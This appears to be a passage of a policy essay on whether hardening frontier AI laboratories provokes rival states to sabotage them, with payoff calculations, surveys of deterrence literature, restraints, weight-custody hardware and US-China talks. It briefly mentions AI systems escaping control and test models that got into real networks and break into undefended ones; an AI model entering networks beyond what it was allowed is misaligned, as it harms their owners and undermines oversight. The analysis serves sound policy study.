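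Hardening a laboratory is poor evidence of its owner's intentions. A government whose laboratory has just suffered sabotage has reason to protect it, whatever it plans to do with the model. Hendrycks and Khoja regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence, but the owner would say the same of its defences. This is the ordinary security dilemma, in which each side would take the other's precautions as proof of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction could still come true, because if officials in Beijing or Washington reason the same way, hardening will alarm them however innocent its purpose.

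### A rival's choice in numbers

A simple calculation can separate the cases in which hardening deters a rival from those in which it makes matters worse. Suppose a rival expects to lose 10 if a project succeeds. It can sabotage the project by cyberattack at a cost of 1, with a 60 per cent chance of stopping it. Or it can fire missiles at a cost of 7, which includes the expected retaliation, with a 50 per cent chance. An attack is worth

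p × L − c

where p is its chance of success, L is the loss the rival fears and c is the cost of attacking. Doing nothing is worth 0. Hardening then cuts the chance of a successful cyberattack to 10 per cent but does not affect missiles.

| Feared loss | Project | Value of cyberattack | Value of missile strike | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Exposed | 5 | −2 | Cyberattack |
| 10 | Hardened | 0 | −2 | No reason to attack |
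| 20 | Exposed | 11 | 3 | Cyberattack |
| 20 | Hardened | 1 | 3 | Missile strike |

If the rival fears a loss of 10, hardening works as its supporters hope. A cyberattack is no longer worthwhile, a missile strike never was, and the rival leaves the project alone. But if the rival fears a loss of 20, hardening leads it to use missiles instead of a cyberattack. The project's chance of surviving an attack then rises only from 40 to 50 per cent, and the two countries may be at war.

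The missile strike becomes the better option once the feared loss exceeds

(7 − 1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 15

At fear levels between 10 and 15, the rival tries the cyberattack even though it will probably fail. While the project is exposed to cyberattack, missiles are never the better choice at any level of fear, because they cost more and work less often. Being vulnerable to hackers can therefore protect a country from a missile strike.

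The result depends heavily on which attacks the hardening covers. If the owner also spreads its work over many sites, so that a missile strike has only a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project, the strike is worth −3 to a rival that fears a loss of 20. If the owner keeps its sites as they are but convincingly threatens severe retaliation, raising the cost of a strike from 7 to 15, the strike is worth −5. In both cases the rival goes back to the cyberattack that will probably fail. The most dangerous programme in the example is therefore one that is well defended against hackers but housed in a single conspicuous building within range of missiles.

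Hardening also takes time, and a rival can watch it happen. A rival that fears a loss of 20 has an expected gain of 11 if it attacks now, but only 3 if it waits until the work is finished. Even the moderately frightened rival, which would not attack after the work is finished, gains 5 by attacking before then. An owner that announces a long building programme therefore tells its rival how long it has to attack on better terms.

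Security measures can also change the feared loss. Suppose the rival sees a 25 per cent chance that the project will cause a harm of 40, which makes the feared loss 10. The owner then isolates its research network, the rival's spies can no longer see the work, and the rival raises its estimate to 50 per cent, doubling the feared loss to 20. Because the same security programme also makes a cyberattack less likely to succeed, it moves the rival from the first row of the table to the last. An owner that hardened its project but found another way to show its progress might move the rival only to the second row.

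Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe much the same danger without numbers. They expect state-backed AI projects to become far harder to hack, partly because such projects could use large numbers of AI systems to fix their own security flaws. If cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, MAIM would depend on missiles alone, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. A state might fire on a data centre, mistakenly believing that its opponent was training its most advanced system there, perhaps because the opponent had started to hide its work. They add that this danger might arise if just one frightened state lost its milder options, even if others kept theirs.

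They also report in a footnote that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving states with leading cyber capabilities. This weakens the argument. If the true chance of success is already close to 10 per cent, no real project is as exposed as the one in the table. Hardening would then barely reduce a rival's chance of success, and a very frightened rival would already prefer missiles. The 2026 tests of frontier models suggest that attackers' chances are improving, but defenders have the same models.

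Despite this danger, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. They think a race to build artificial general intelligence would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater. They expect deterrence by sabotage to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without large data centres, leaving rivals with no obvious target.

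### Strong enough for terrorists, weak enough for states

Hendrycks and colleagues, who support MAIM, still want laboratories secure enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model on principle. They worry more about a public release of weights that could help someone build a biological weapon than about theft by a superpower. But they oppose trying to keep out the most capable states, because that could take years and would drive away the many foreign researchers American companies rely on. They also warn that it would "heighten MAIM escalation risks".

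*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if security is strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for states to observe the project and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, this range would begin around SL3 and end before SL5, since SL4 already stops most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies.

The band probably exists today, mostly by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3, near the bottom of the band, and the bottom is rising as AI makes criminals more capable. For the band to last, the top would have to rise at least as fast, so states would have to keep their advantage over criminals in attacking AI laboratories. States may manage this because they have more money, more staff and networks of human agents. But an owner cannot ensure that only foreign governments exploit a flaw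 in its software, and cheap models are making flaws easier for everyone to find.

Security that a Chinese agency could get past might stop a country with fewer skilled hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A level of security that suited relations between the United States and China could therefore push Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal, towards war.

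In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests that frontier AI may be so hard to protect that the only options for the United States and China are a joint push for high security, with designs that researchers everywhere can test, and insecurity for both. He prefers the joint push. Each country can imagine a few situations in which it would want to break into the other's nuclear command system, he writes, but on the whole each would rather the other's nuclear security were strong. He thinks they might come to see AI the same way, and could at least agree on a minimum level of security for the five to ten most capable projects.

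Separating theft from sabotage would widen the band. An attack on a data centre's cooling or power supply can halt a model without giving anyone a copy. An owner could therefore guard the weights as closely as it liked and leave the power supply about as exposed as any factory's. Terrorists who attacked the power supply might cause an expensive blackout but would not obtain a weapon.

This arrangement has drawbacks for the rival. Strong theft protection hides what the project is doing, so the rival would know how to stop it but not when. A blackout also only delays a project that has backup copies of its weights. Stealing weights is also on the MAIM ladder. A reader's comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* explains that theft belongs there because a stolen copy narrows the gap between the two states, and that gap makes the leader's project dangerous.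 Theft is one of the least violent ways to narrow the gap, so an owner who makes it impossible leaves a frightened rival with destructive methods.

Vulnerability to missiles is the easiest kind to limit to states, because few terrorists have missiles that could destroy a large data centre. It is also the kind that both sides should least want to rely on. A government that secured everything against hackers and left its data centres vulnerable only to missiles would technically meet the condition, but it would fall in the worst row of the table.

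### Doubts about the threat

All of this matters less if the threat of sabotage would not restrain anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

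Rehman and his colleagues also question whether a developer would give in to a threat of sabotage. A developer loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. The threat works only if an attack would do the developer more harm than losing the project, for example by starting a war, and then the attacker has reason to hesitate too.

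Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a determined developer. Rivals can tie it to particularly risky methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors without human help. The developer might then choose a safer method. It would also have to spend heavily on hardening, leaving less money for research. This reply is in tension with their warning, because it counts hardening as a useful expense that the threat imposes on a developer, while the warning counts it as evidence that the developer is belligerent.

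Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that most of the conditions for deterrence are missing. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who ordered it and can be confident of hitting back. AI advances in small steps, none of which looks serious enough to justify an attack, and some of the progress may be hidden. Sabotage might fail, and its victim could rebuild the data centre or move the training elsewhere. The attacker also has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might decide that even a cyberattack on an American project was too dangerous.

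Hendrycks and Khoja think this comparison applies the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack afterwards, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project beforehand, so they argue it doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. They point out that no rival has brought down the American power grid by cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The example is fair, but blacking out a country is plainly hostile, and training a model is not. A government is more likely to commit a forbidden act without realising if the act is vaguely defined.

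*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states may struggle to observe a rival's AI progress. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which leave little trace. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than competing models. Breakthroughs might also come faster than spies can report them, and the work is spread across many laboratories.

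Arnold says American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and recommend an attack. It might also miss a new design altogether and do nothing while China pulled ahead. He adds that a spy close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its methods, so a laboratory cannot safely tolerate the spying that MAIM relies on.

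If rivals can barely see each other's progress now, a laboratory that isolates its network deprives them of less information than the MAIM argument assumes. But the mistakes Arnold describes become more likely as each side sees less, and a government that knows its information is poor may prefer to act too early rather than too late.

### Protection without the threat

Mueller makes the fullest case for protecting AI projects from attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches, according to which part of the attacker's calculation each changes.

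"Protect and preempt" lowers the attacker's chance of success. A state can intercept attacks, hide or harden its facilities, and spread its work over enough sites to survive the loss of any one. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, because the attacker faces them whatever the owner later decides. But the owner must fund most of them in advance, they slow research, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected. They deter attacks only if attacking is costly. In the earlier example, if a cyberattack cost 0.1 instead of 1, a rival that feared a loss of 10 would still gain 0.9 by trying it against the hardened project. The approach can also include striking the rival's means of attack first, which is an offensive act.

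"Threaten and respond" discourages attacks through the threat of retaliation. It may be cheaper than protecting everything, especially for a country like the United States that already maintains forces to fight a major war. But small or ambiguous attacks do not seem to justify a large response, and the victim may not know whom to punish. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI projects might not be enough, because a state that is losing the race could gladly accept damage to its weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. Mueller notes that a government can make its threats more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, since a strike there would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend remote sites, which would save lives in an attack but would also make states more willing to consider one.

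"Reassure and reward" gives rivals more reason not to attack. A leading state could share some of the technology, be more open about its work, or even leave its data centres deliberately vulnerable. Mueller is cautious about all of these. Reputations change slowly, and rivals notice whatever fits their suspicions. Vulnerability reassures rivals only if they believe they could inflict enough damage to constrain the owner's behaviour. That would be hard to arrange for an American industry spread across many private companies.

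He expects governments to combine the approaches, although protection removes the vulnerability that reassures rivals, and openness that calms a rival may also show it where to strike. But he finds that many protective measures do little harm to the other approaches, and he particularly favours better ways to identify who carried out an attack. He is right that most protection adds little offensive power. But the hardened project in the example has no more offensive power than the exposed one, and the very frightened rival still turns to missiles. Protection can provoke a rival by removing its option of sabotage, even when it adds no offensive power.

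Two later proposals from RAND build on the protective approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of artificial general intelligence, whoever builds it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down, and it draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

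The Rideout strategy reduces what a country stands to lose from a rival's breakthrough, which is the feared loss in the example. If China adopted the strategy and came to expect a loss of 10 instead of 20 from an American success, hardened American data centres would deter an attack instead of prompting a missile strike. The United States cannot lower China's expected loss by hardening its own data centres. The reduction depends on what China does to protect itself, and on whether American capabilities leave it any means of doing so.

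Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They would also hide, disperse and defend their own AI facilities, keep up with each other's advances, and gather better intelligence. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of second-strike forces, because both sides would have to keep their first strikes ready.

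Mazarr's plan also has an internal tension, because concealing facilities makes it harder for each country to gather the intelligence he wants both to have. He relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that neither country reaches a single moment when it must attack or submit. If he is right, the feared loss may never reach 20. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite, because they think a fully automated research programme could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Much of the dispute over hardening stems from these different views about the speed of progress.

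Wildeford and Delaney outline a harsher alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides how advanced they are and commits itself in advance to massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. It would preserve the chance of what they call a decisive American victory. A programme with that purpose would fail any test of a defensive posture, even if every measure in it were protective.

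### How much rivals fear now

There is little direct evidence of how governments would choose, and the debate over MAIM draws its precedents from nuclear programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have used both covert sabotage and force against Iran's programme. Neither the supporters of MAIM nor these critics cite a documented case of a state sabotaging a frontier AI project, although successful covert sabotage would be hard to document.

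*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought that it would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first recommended more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Because they were advising on policy in a game, their answers are weak evidence of how often real leaders would attack, but they do support the idea that the decision to attack depends on whether leaders expect such an advantage.

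*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a sequence of mathematical games. In one version, both sides end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the race less stable. Adding dangers that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control, can create conditions for them to cooperate against the spread of the technology.

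*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence. It also advises the US government to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These are recommendations, not policy, but Chinese officials can read them. They give Beijing a legitimate reason to guard its laboratories and make it awkward for Washington to call that security a sign of bad intentions.

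The same analysts do not think a breakthrough would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. They find that artificial general intelligence is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that most reports on Chinese official thinking found no sense that a decisive defeat was approaching. Chinese officials have grown more worried since, but their reported response to Mythos in August went no further than preparing sanctions.

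This looks more like moderate fear than extreme fear, and if so, hardening is safer now than it will be just before a breakthrough. An owner who intends to protect its data centres has reason to start early, defend against missiles as well as hackers, and keep the rival informed enough that it does not mistake the construction for the last stage of a bid for dominance. If the owner waits until its model is doing most of its own research, it will be building these defences when a rival is most likely to question their purpose.

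## Choose restraints that reduce the remaining threat

Better security does not change a model's ability to attack. An owner who wants to alarm a rival less can give up some of that ability, help the rival defend itself, or let the rival see more of what the owner is doing. None of these steps requires weakening security, and some require strong security.

### Limits on military and intelligence use

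The most direct restraint is a promise not to use the model for certain purposes. A company can put the promise in a contract with its government, a legislature can make it law, or two states can agree on it. The government loses a useful tool, and it may punish a company that insists on such a promise, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The limits in that dispute would have done little to reduce the threat to a foreign rival. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and an intelligence officer who used Claude to break into a Chinese ministry would breach neither limit. A limit that addressed the threat revealed by the 2026 tests would have to forbid breaking into other countries' networks, or at least those that run power grids, hospitals and nuclear forces. The narrower ban is more likely to be accepted, because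 no intelligence service will readily give up a tool that helps it spy.

A rival would have trouble checking either version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that monitoring a model's use means monitoring every running copy. It suggests confining the weights to a few data centres, which requires extremely strong security, even against the owner's own staff, and a way for another party to verify it. A rival therefore has a reason to want the weights secured, because a government whose weights had spread through a dozen agencies and contractors could not show that none of them was using a copy for espionage.

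Checks would also have to be frequent. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to get through Zero Energy. At that pace, a single copy could get through about 47 similar undefended networks between monthly inspections, and an owner can run many copies at once.

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that foreign audiences believe actions over words. He expects inducements to work best when the benefits are continuous but depend on good behaviour. A limit that each side renewed every few months, if the other had kept it, would therefore work better than a single declaration. One sign of failure is a loosened contract, as when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" to be written into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Another would be an offensive hacking unit gaining access to the model under an exception nobody will describe.

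### Defensive use while the weights stay locked

An owner can let outsiders use a model to find and repair flaws without giving them the weights. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave this access to about 40 invited organisations. OpenAI's trusted-access programme is open to applications, and gives applicants who prove their identity and defensive purpose a model that refuses fewer security requests. Glasswing is easier to police, but OpenAI's approach should reach more of the small firms and volunteers who maintain important software. Both use the owner's computing power and create new ways for intruders to gain access, as the reported intrusion on Glasswing's first day suggests.

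Neither programme was built to help a rival state. Chinese officials reportedly wanted access to Anthropic's systems but did not have it. The American ban on foreign users in June 2026 shut out even defenders in allied countries. Small hospitals and water companies also largely miss out, because they have nobody to operate such a model even if they qualify.

They can still benefit from the repairs. A Chinese bank that runs Linux gets the same kernel patches as an American one. Suppose a rival has 100 important networks, of which 60 run widely shared software and 40 run domestic software. The owner's model could enter 50 of the first group and 30 of the second. If repairs to the shared software cut the 50 to 25, the total number of exposed networks falls from 80 to 55, but the 30 exposed networks that run domestic software remain exposed.

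To fix those, the rival would need a model of its own or access to the owner's. Access would mean sending its ministries' source code to a foreign company, which few governments would do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a technique called DistilLock that might avoid this. It runs a company's model inside a protected part of the customer's device, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. But a rival state would then have the hardware containing the weights in its own laboratory, and as much time as it liked to extract them.

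*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes organising defensive work among allies. It compares this work to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous pathogens to design protection against them. A small coalition would do the most sensitive work, with wider circles for suppliers, testing institutes and finally the rest of the world. The paper also argues that the United States and its allies should secure an advantage in frontier AI. A rival would therefore see the coalition as an alliance seeking an advantage as well as a defensive project, and would receive only what the coalition shared with the rest of the world.

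A rival can partly check such a programme by watching the patches. It can search shared software with its own models and see whether the owner has already reported the flaws it finds. The programme is failing if the delay between finding and reporting flaws grows, or if the owner's intelligence service turns out to have used flaws that the company knew about but did not report.

### Publishing results

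In her chapter of the volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what a rival's AI can do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, because states would share an understanding of the risks. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous, because it leads companies to cut corners. An owner can publish its test results without settling that dispute, because publishing them doesn't require it to develop AI faster.

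The effect depends on whether the rival believes the results. In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 40 had a feared loss of 20 and preferred a missile strike on a hardened project. Suppose an outside institute now tests the model and reports that it cannot do this harm. If a harmless model would get that report 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent, the rival's estimate should fall to

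0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

The feared loss falls to 10, and the rival no longer has a reason to attack. If the rival thinks the owner could get a clean report for a dangerous model as easily as for a safe one, its estimate stays at 50 per cent despite the publication, and it still has a reason to attack.

Honest results can also alarm foreign governments. With the same figures, a report that the model can do the harm raises the estimate to about 88 per cent and the feared loss to 35. AISI's December results were closer to this case. Publishing them helped defenders prepare but gave foreign governments no reason to worry less. The owner of an alarming model therefore needs to combine disclosure with another restraint.

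Zelikow and colleagues write that companies "should not grade their own homework", and want government institutes to evaluate models and publish analyses. The institutes would need access to the companies' internal workings while protecting their intellectual property. A foreign government might trust an American or British institute little more than it trusts the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a technical aid, in which the chips that run a test sign a certificate confirming how they produced the result. Developers have already released a limited version. Such a certificate could show that the result came from the named model, but not that the owner has no better model elsewhere.

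Disclosure has to stop short of details like the withheld cryptographic findings. An owner can say that its model finds weaknesses in encryption without saying how. Disclosure is failing when an owner reports only on models it already sells, or publishes its results after its government has been using the model for months.

### Resilience in place of superiority

Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium centres on resilience. He expects advanced AI to cause a growing number of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on infrastructure or a system that escapes control. He thinks few of the deliberate attacks will come from great powers, and that none will let one country dominate the rest. He therefore argues that the United States should protect critical infrastructure, greatly improve its cybersecurity, train the public, plan for disaster recovery and prepare to keep services running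 in a reduced form. It should also restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them.

Most of these measures threaten nobody. A hospital that can work on paper for a week poses no danger to China, and a foreign government can follow much of the work through budgets, regulations and public exercises. The measures do reduce efficiency, and Mueller expects private companies to resist that loss if they are not convinced they need the protection.

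Resilience raises the same problem as missile defence, however, because a country that can withstand a cyberattack has less to fear from retaliation if it attacks first. Mazarr also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so his posture is not purely defensive. It differs from what McNamara feared because Mazarr wants the other side to be resilient too, and asks the United States to avoid falling decisively behind rather than to dominate.

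It is hard to check whether a country is only trying to "stay even", because a country that is unsure how far its rival has progressed will want some margin for error, and if both add a margin, they are racing. A rival should look at what the other country spends money on. If a government announces a resilience strategy and then spends nearly all its new money on larger models and offensive units, the strategy has failed.

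### Hardware that shows how a model is used

Gekker and colleagues describe SL5-level hardware called a secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system and would accept only a short list of commands, mainly to run the model. Outsiders could use remote attestation to confirm that a module was genuine and correctly configured before anyone loaded weights into it.

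The hardware can certify that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, but it cannot prove what a rival also wants to know, which is whether the network that the model examined belonged to the person asking. An inspector might do better to ask for proof of what the module is connected to, since a model that can reach only its owner's networks cannot directly enter anyone else's. Staff could still take an exploit out of the building and use it by hand.

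Whoever holds the encryption keys controls much of the system. In the protected hardware now on sale, the manufacturer holds them by default, so a Chinese inspector would often have to trust an American chip company. Gekker and colleagues think secure weight modules may need a different arrangement and want designers to choose it early. The rival would also have to rule out copies running on undeclared machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but finds major technical challenges and serious trade-offs in making them tamper-proof.

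*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that existing hardware can already protect weights without purpose-built chips, which may be true against ordinary thieves. Gekker and colleagues argue, in effect, that current products were not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states, which are the adversaries that matter here. They cite estimates that tamper resistance at that level will take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. They aim for the module to slow a model by less than 10 per cent. Even with the module in place, a rival could still use the model's answers to build an imitation.

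Custody is failing if modules go missing from the inventory, if a software update changes their attestations and the owner cannot explain why, or if only the owner can read the evidence.

### A cartel that marks military AI

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to move military AI out of that zone. Members would put cryptographic identifiers in military systems, run them on distinctive chips or separate networks, and make their decisions easier for people to follow than a civilian model's. Auditors would check for these markings. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to receive military AI or security guarantees from members.

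Companies might join for financial reasons. Some businesses accept certification because customers pay more for certified goods, such as wood from well-managed forests. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also pay for enforcement that no company could manage alone, such as customs checks on diamonds. AI companies have similar reasons to join, since governments are large customers and will probably make rules anyway.

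The obvious way for a cartel member to cheat is to use an unmarked civilian model for military work. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members will be tempted, and say the cartel can work only if no member can hide an advantage for long, the advantage is not large enough to eliminate an opponent, and the audits do not reveal secrets that weaken members in other ways. Their scheme therefore suits steady progress and would fail if a single breakthrough could give one member a decisive advantage.

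The cartel also suits some weapons better than others. An inspector might be able to tell a missile's targeting system from a delivery drone's. But a model that breaks into networks doesn't need a missile, and Vaynman and Volpe say AI will make cyber tools even harder to tell apart. The cartel is probably the weakest of these restraints against the threat that the 2026 tests revealed.

This restraint would require armed forces to give up quick access to ordinary commercial models. The Pentagon is moving toward such access instead, as Hegseth's orders show. If soldiers and office workers use the same product, an inspector cannot tell a military model from a civilian one.

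More ambitious owners could put a model under the shared custody of several states, so that none could run it alone. Rivals could also exchange protection techniques, as the United States tried to do with nuclear safety, so that neither loses a dangerous model to terrorists.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have adopted none of these restraints, but they have agreed to talk. Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both sides published short statements. The two nearly identical texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the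 technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text calls it AI.

If a model under test accidentally got into a Chinese power company, as several got into real networks in the summer of 2026, a prompt explanation through the channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send such warnings. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what would happen after an alert, or which incidents were serious enough to report.

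China's statement also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The statement was one page long and gave few details.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these were. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with the technology. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge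 of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Even a written commitment to keep humans involved in decisions would leave most of the threat in place, because a government could comply by having an officer approve every intrusion into a foreign network. Neither government has publicly agreed to limit its use of models for espionage, to open its tests to the other, or to let anyone verify where its model weights are. The talks are still useful, because a country needs a contact in the other government before it can negotiate anything more demanding.

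### Two programmes with the same locks

Two hypothetical programmes, Harbour and Quarry, own equally capable models and protect them with identical hardware, guards and vetting. Harbour belongs to a company. It publishes the results of outside tests, repairs software that other countries use, and accepts verified limits on offensive use by both its customers and its own government. Quarry serves a secret state project.

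As in the earlier example, the owner's country and the rival each start with 10 points of defence and 6 of offence, and the model adds 3 points to its owner's defence and 5 to its owner's offence. Harbour's repairs raise the rival's defence by 2, and its limits make 3 of the 5 new offence points unusable. Quarry shares nothing and sets no limits.

| | Harbour | Quarry |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival knows of the model | Dated results from outside tests | Rumours and guesses |
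| What the locks deny the rival | A copy, and remote sabotage | The same, and most other information |
| Rival's defence minus owner's offence | 12 − 8 = 4 | 10 − 11 = −1 |
| Stake in the race | 5.6 | 8 |
| Rival's feared loss | 10 | 20 |
| Rival's best response | Leave it alone | Missile strike |

Harbour's rival has the same margin of safety as before the model existed, while Quarry's rival is exposed. Although their locks provide the same protection, Harbour's posture is defensive enough by Møller's condition and Quarry's is not.

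In the racing example, when theft succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the winner expects 9 and a loser to Quarry expects 1, because it gets nothing without a copy. The stake is the difference, 8. If the winner instead shares as Harbour does, and sharing is worth 3 to a loser without a copy, the loser expects 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and the stake falls to 5.6. The expected gain from racing then falls from 1.6 to 1.12, only slightly more than its cost of 1.

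The feared losses assume that the rival sees a 25 per cent chance of a harm of 40 from Harbour, whose test results it can read, and a 50 per cent chance of the same harm from Quarry. If the rival has nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, neither model is likely to threaten its existence. But Harbour can publish tests and accept limits that cover nuclear command systems. Nobody outside Quarry can tell whether its staff are repairing hospital software or looking for the rival's submarines, so the rival has to consider the second possibility.

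Harbour would still fail the strict standard of premise 3. A stolen copy would raise the rival's defence to 13, but the repairs raise it only to 12, so the locks leave the rival one point less safe than if it had stolen a copy. Harbour also learns of each flaw before anyone else does, and the rival has to trust Harbour to report them all.

The limits matter more, because Harbour's government could remove them. The June ban showed how quickly Washington can override a company's plans, and a similar order could put Harbour's model to work for an intelligence agency. The model's offence would return to 11 against the rival's defence of 12. If Harbour's next model then added 2 points of offence and the repairs stopped, the rival would be at −1, where Quarry's rival is now. The locks would look the same throughout, and the hardware that might reveal the change is still years away.
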